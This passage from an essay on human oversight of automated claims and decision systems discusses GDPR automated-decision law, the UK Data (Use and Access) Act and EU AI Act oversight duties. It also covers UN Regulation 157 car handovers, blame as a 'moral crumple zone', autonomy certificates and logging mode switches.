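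The CJEU held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse consumers' loan applications in almost all cases. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe the woman no explanation, and the bank generally could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had reached the score.

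Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the ruling relied on a factual finding about how banks used the scores. Calling a system an adviser therefore doesn't settle its legal status. The same gap does not arise for the insurer, because one company both produces the proposal and makes the decision. But if handlers almost always follow the system's proposals to refuse, a court could still conclude that they have left the decision to the system.

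The CJEU did not say how often this has to happen. If tests with planted mistakes show that reviewers approve out of habit, the insurer may already be making automated decisions without having switched modes.

The insurer must also make its legal preparations before a switch. The GDPR requires it to disclose automated decision-making when it collects a customer's data. If a claim might later move to autonomous execution, the insurer should tell the customer at the start, know which GDPR exception allows this, and have handlers free to review decisions on request.

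The content of a claim can also rule out a mode. If a customer writes that the damp is making her asthma worse, the claim now includes health data. The system may not base an automated decision on that data without her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. Without either, the simplest response is to defer the claim to a handler.

### The British test

The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced the United Kingdom's version of Article 22, and the new rules took full effect on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, Erskine-Fox describes a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Organisations can now automate most significant decisions if they inform people and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

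Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging this must consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can further define meaningful human involvement, and the UK's data protection regulator began consulting on new guidance in March 2026.

The Act uses a looser test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if no human has an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. The difference matters when a system announces a payment and sends it an hour later unless a handler objects. A handler who is away for that hour has had an opportunity to intervene, but his involvement was hardly meaningful.

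An insurer with customers on both sides of the Irish border could therefore need a legal exception to switch modes on one side but only safeguards on the other.

### What the EU AI Act requires of oversight

The EU's AI Act sets further duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for credit scoring and for pricing life and health insurance, but not for home insurance claims, so the duties probably don't apply to the water-damage insurer. The Act is still useful as a general standard for human oversight.

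The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current official text, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must suit the risks, the level of autonomy and the context. As far as is appropriate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
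- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, delays them until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a lender activates a dormant autonomous mode in 2028, it might argue that it has changed only a setting, but a regulator might consider the change in who makes the decision a significant design change.

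The duties fall on companies rather than on the individual overseer. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. Preparing overseers becomes harder when the mode changes during operation, because a handler needs separate training for each mode. Under recommendation she needs to judge one file at a time, while under autonomous execution she needs to follow error rates, investigate samples and know how to stop payments.

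Data can also change without any change in autonomy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that other articles of the Act cover data governance, accuracy and robustness. Article 14 does not mention the state of the data, but the risks it refers to could include a storm that makes the insurer's old records a poor guide.

An overseer can probably meet these demands if she learns of a switch a week ahead and has trained for both modes. A sudden switch is much harder to handle, and Article 14 sets no minimum time for taking over. A company could therefore provide a stop button and a trained overseer, yet leave her too little time to decide whether to press it.

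### A handover rule for cars

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is a rare rule that specifies a handover in detail. It covers cars that steer, accelerate and brake by themselves within a motorway lane, at up to 130 km/h. The United Nations (2020) treaty record lists 57 parties to the regulation, which first took effect in January 2021. A handover works as follows:

1. The car issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, using a visual signal and a sound or vibration. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, it must do so early enough to stop before the event if the driver never responds. For an unexpected event, it must do so as soon as it detects the problem.
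2. The car keeps driving. It turns off any film on its built-in screens and makes the warning stronger within four seconds.
3. The driver takes hold of the wheel. Before the system switches off in response, it checks that he is attentive, for example by tracking where he is looking.
4. If the driver does not respond, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, which brings it to a stop. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand began, except after a severe failure, when it may begin at once.

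The car also has to monitor whether the driver is available before it needs him. It looks for at least two signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and head movement.

At 130 km/h, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the normal limit for the manoeuvre, it needs another 163 metres to stop. If it holds its speed during the ten-second warning, it must issue the demand at least 524 metres before a known exit. But its sensors need a range of only 150 metres at that speed, which the car covers in about four seconds. The driver is therefore no safeguard against a stationary obstacle, and the car must be able to brake by itself. The regulation's main strength is that it gives the driver time by not relying on him in an emergency.

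### An equivalent for decision systems

Most of these requirements have a counterpart in claims handling.

| Rule for cars | Equivalent for claims |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer declares which situations trigger a demand | The insurer lists its triggers and tests them |
| The demand for a known event leaves time to stop first | The handover leaves time to put the claim on hold before a deadline |
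| The car keeps driving until the driver takes over | The system keeps the claim until a named handler accepts it |
| The car checks that the driver is available | The system checks that the handler is on shift and has time |
| If nobody responds, the car stops | If nobody responds, the system moves the claim to a safe fallback and alerts a second handler |
| After this stop, the system stays off until the next engine start | The system can't resume the claim until a person has dealt with the cause |

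The ten-second minimum doesn't carry over to office work, so a regulator could require each organisation to declare a time budget for handovers and show that its staff can meet it on slow cases. Carmakers already have to declare and demonstrate much of how their systems behave. The budget would also need to limit how many handovers can happen at once.

### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who had little control over a failure can still be blamed for it, and she calls that person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a human operator can take the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France 447, where public accounts concentrated on the pilots' errors. Adaptive autonomy increases this risk because it can bring a person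 in just as things go wrong, and the last decision is then recorded as theirs.

Arguably, it can be fair to hold a person responsible if they have clear authority and enough time, and if logs show who did what. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It recommends evidence such as a named reviewer, the decisions that person may make, the trigger for stepping in, and a way to escalate problems.

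A late handover tests both arguments. Suppose the insurer must answer a storm claim by 17:00. The system gets stuck at 11:00 but keeps trying until 16:00, when it passes the claim to a handler and proposes refusing the roof repair as old damage. Two similar claims arrive at the same time, and each of the three takes 40 minutes to understand, so the handler has two hours of work and one hour to do it. He accepts the proposal at 16:55. The refusal is wrong, and rain ruins the bedroom below the roof.

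If the log shows only the handler's approval, he will probably take the blame, as Elish's argument implies. A fuller log would show that the system had been stuck for five hours and that the three claims arrived together. Most of the responsibility would then belong to the people who set the handover rule. If the handler knew he could send a holding reply, he would share some responsibility for not sending one. If he had received this claim alone at 10:00 and opened it at 16:50, it would be fair to hold him mainly responsible.

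The reply therefore works only if the handler has authority and time, and logs are kept. Logs alone can make the injustice worse, because they record that the handler clicked without showing whether he had a real choice.

The insurer has to answer to the customer, whoever takes the blame inside the company. Under the GDPR, it must be able to show that it handled her data lawfully. A rushed approval may not count as meaningful human involvement. The insurer would then have made an automated decision, perhaps without the safeguards the law requires.

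### Who may widen autonomy

Under UN Regulation 157, only the driver can switch the automation on, but either the driver or the car can start the return to manual control. Decision systems could follow a similar rule. Any claims handler could return a claim to recommendation mode, but only a named manager could allow autonomous execution for a whole type of claim, based on audit results.

An outside body could also set an upper limit on an agent's autonomy through the autonomy certificates that Feng and colleagues propose. The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", a set of evidence that the agent stays at or below a stated level. The issuer, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests before granting the certificate. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata. The issuer could speed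 up renewal after minor changes to the agent's tools or environment.

A certificate of this kind allows adaptive autonomy, because the agent could switch modes freely below the limit. But it certifies how much the agent does without its user, not how often the agent is right. It might also stay valid after a storm changes the insurer's claims, because the agent's tools and software may not have changed, even though the earlier evidence for autonomy may no longer apply. For adaptive systems, the certificate should probably also lapse when recent audit results are missing or the audited cases no longer resemble the current ones.

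### What to record at each switch

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to log events that help identify risks and monitor operation, but it does not explicitly list mode changes. Under Article 26, organisations must keep these logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the insurer if it relies on its annual audit to find overpayments. The rules for cars are more specific and require a record of each activation, deactivation and transition demand, with the reason, date, time to within a second and software version.

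A record for the insurer might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| **Change** | Burst-hose claims in one region move from autonomous execution to recommendation |
| **Trigger** | Five errors in 40 audits, which is the alarm limit |
| **Evidence** | The audited claims, the period they cover, the software version and any known faults in the data |
| **Time** | Alarm at 09:10, switch at 09:12, message to handlers at 09:15, first acceptance at 09:40 |
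| **Authority** | A standing rule approved by the head of claims, which the duty manager could override |
| **Open cases** | 31 unfinished claims, with their deadlines and promises to customers |
| **Conditions for return** | No more than one error in 56 new audits, then approval by the head of claims |

The insurer should also record refused requests to switch modes. If a handler asks on Monday to stop automatic payments and a manager refuses, that matters in deciding who answers for payments found to be wrong on Friday.

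A log of switches will still not show approval gradually becoming habitual, so the insurer should keep the results of its tests with planted mistakes alongside the log.
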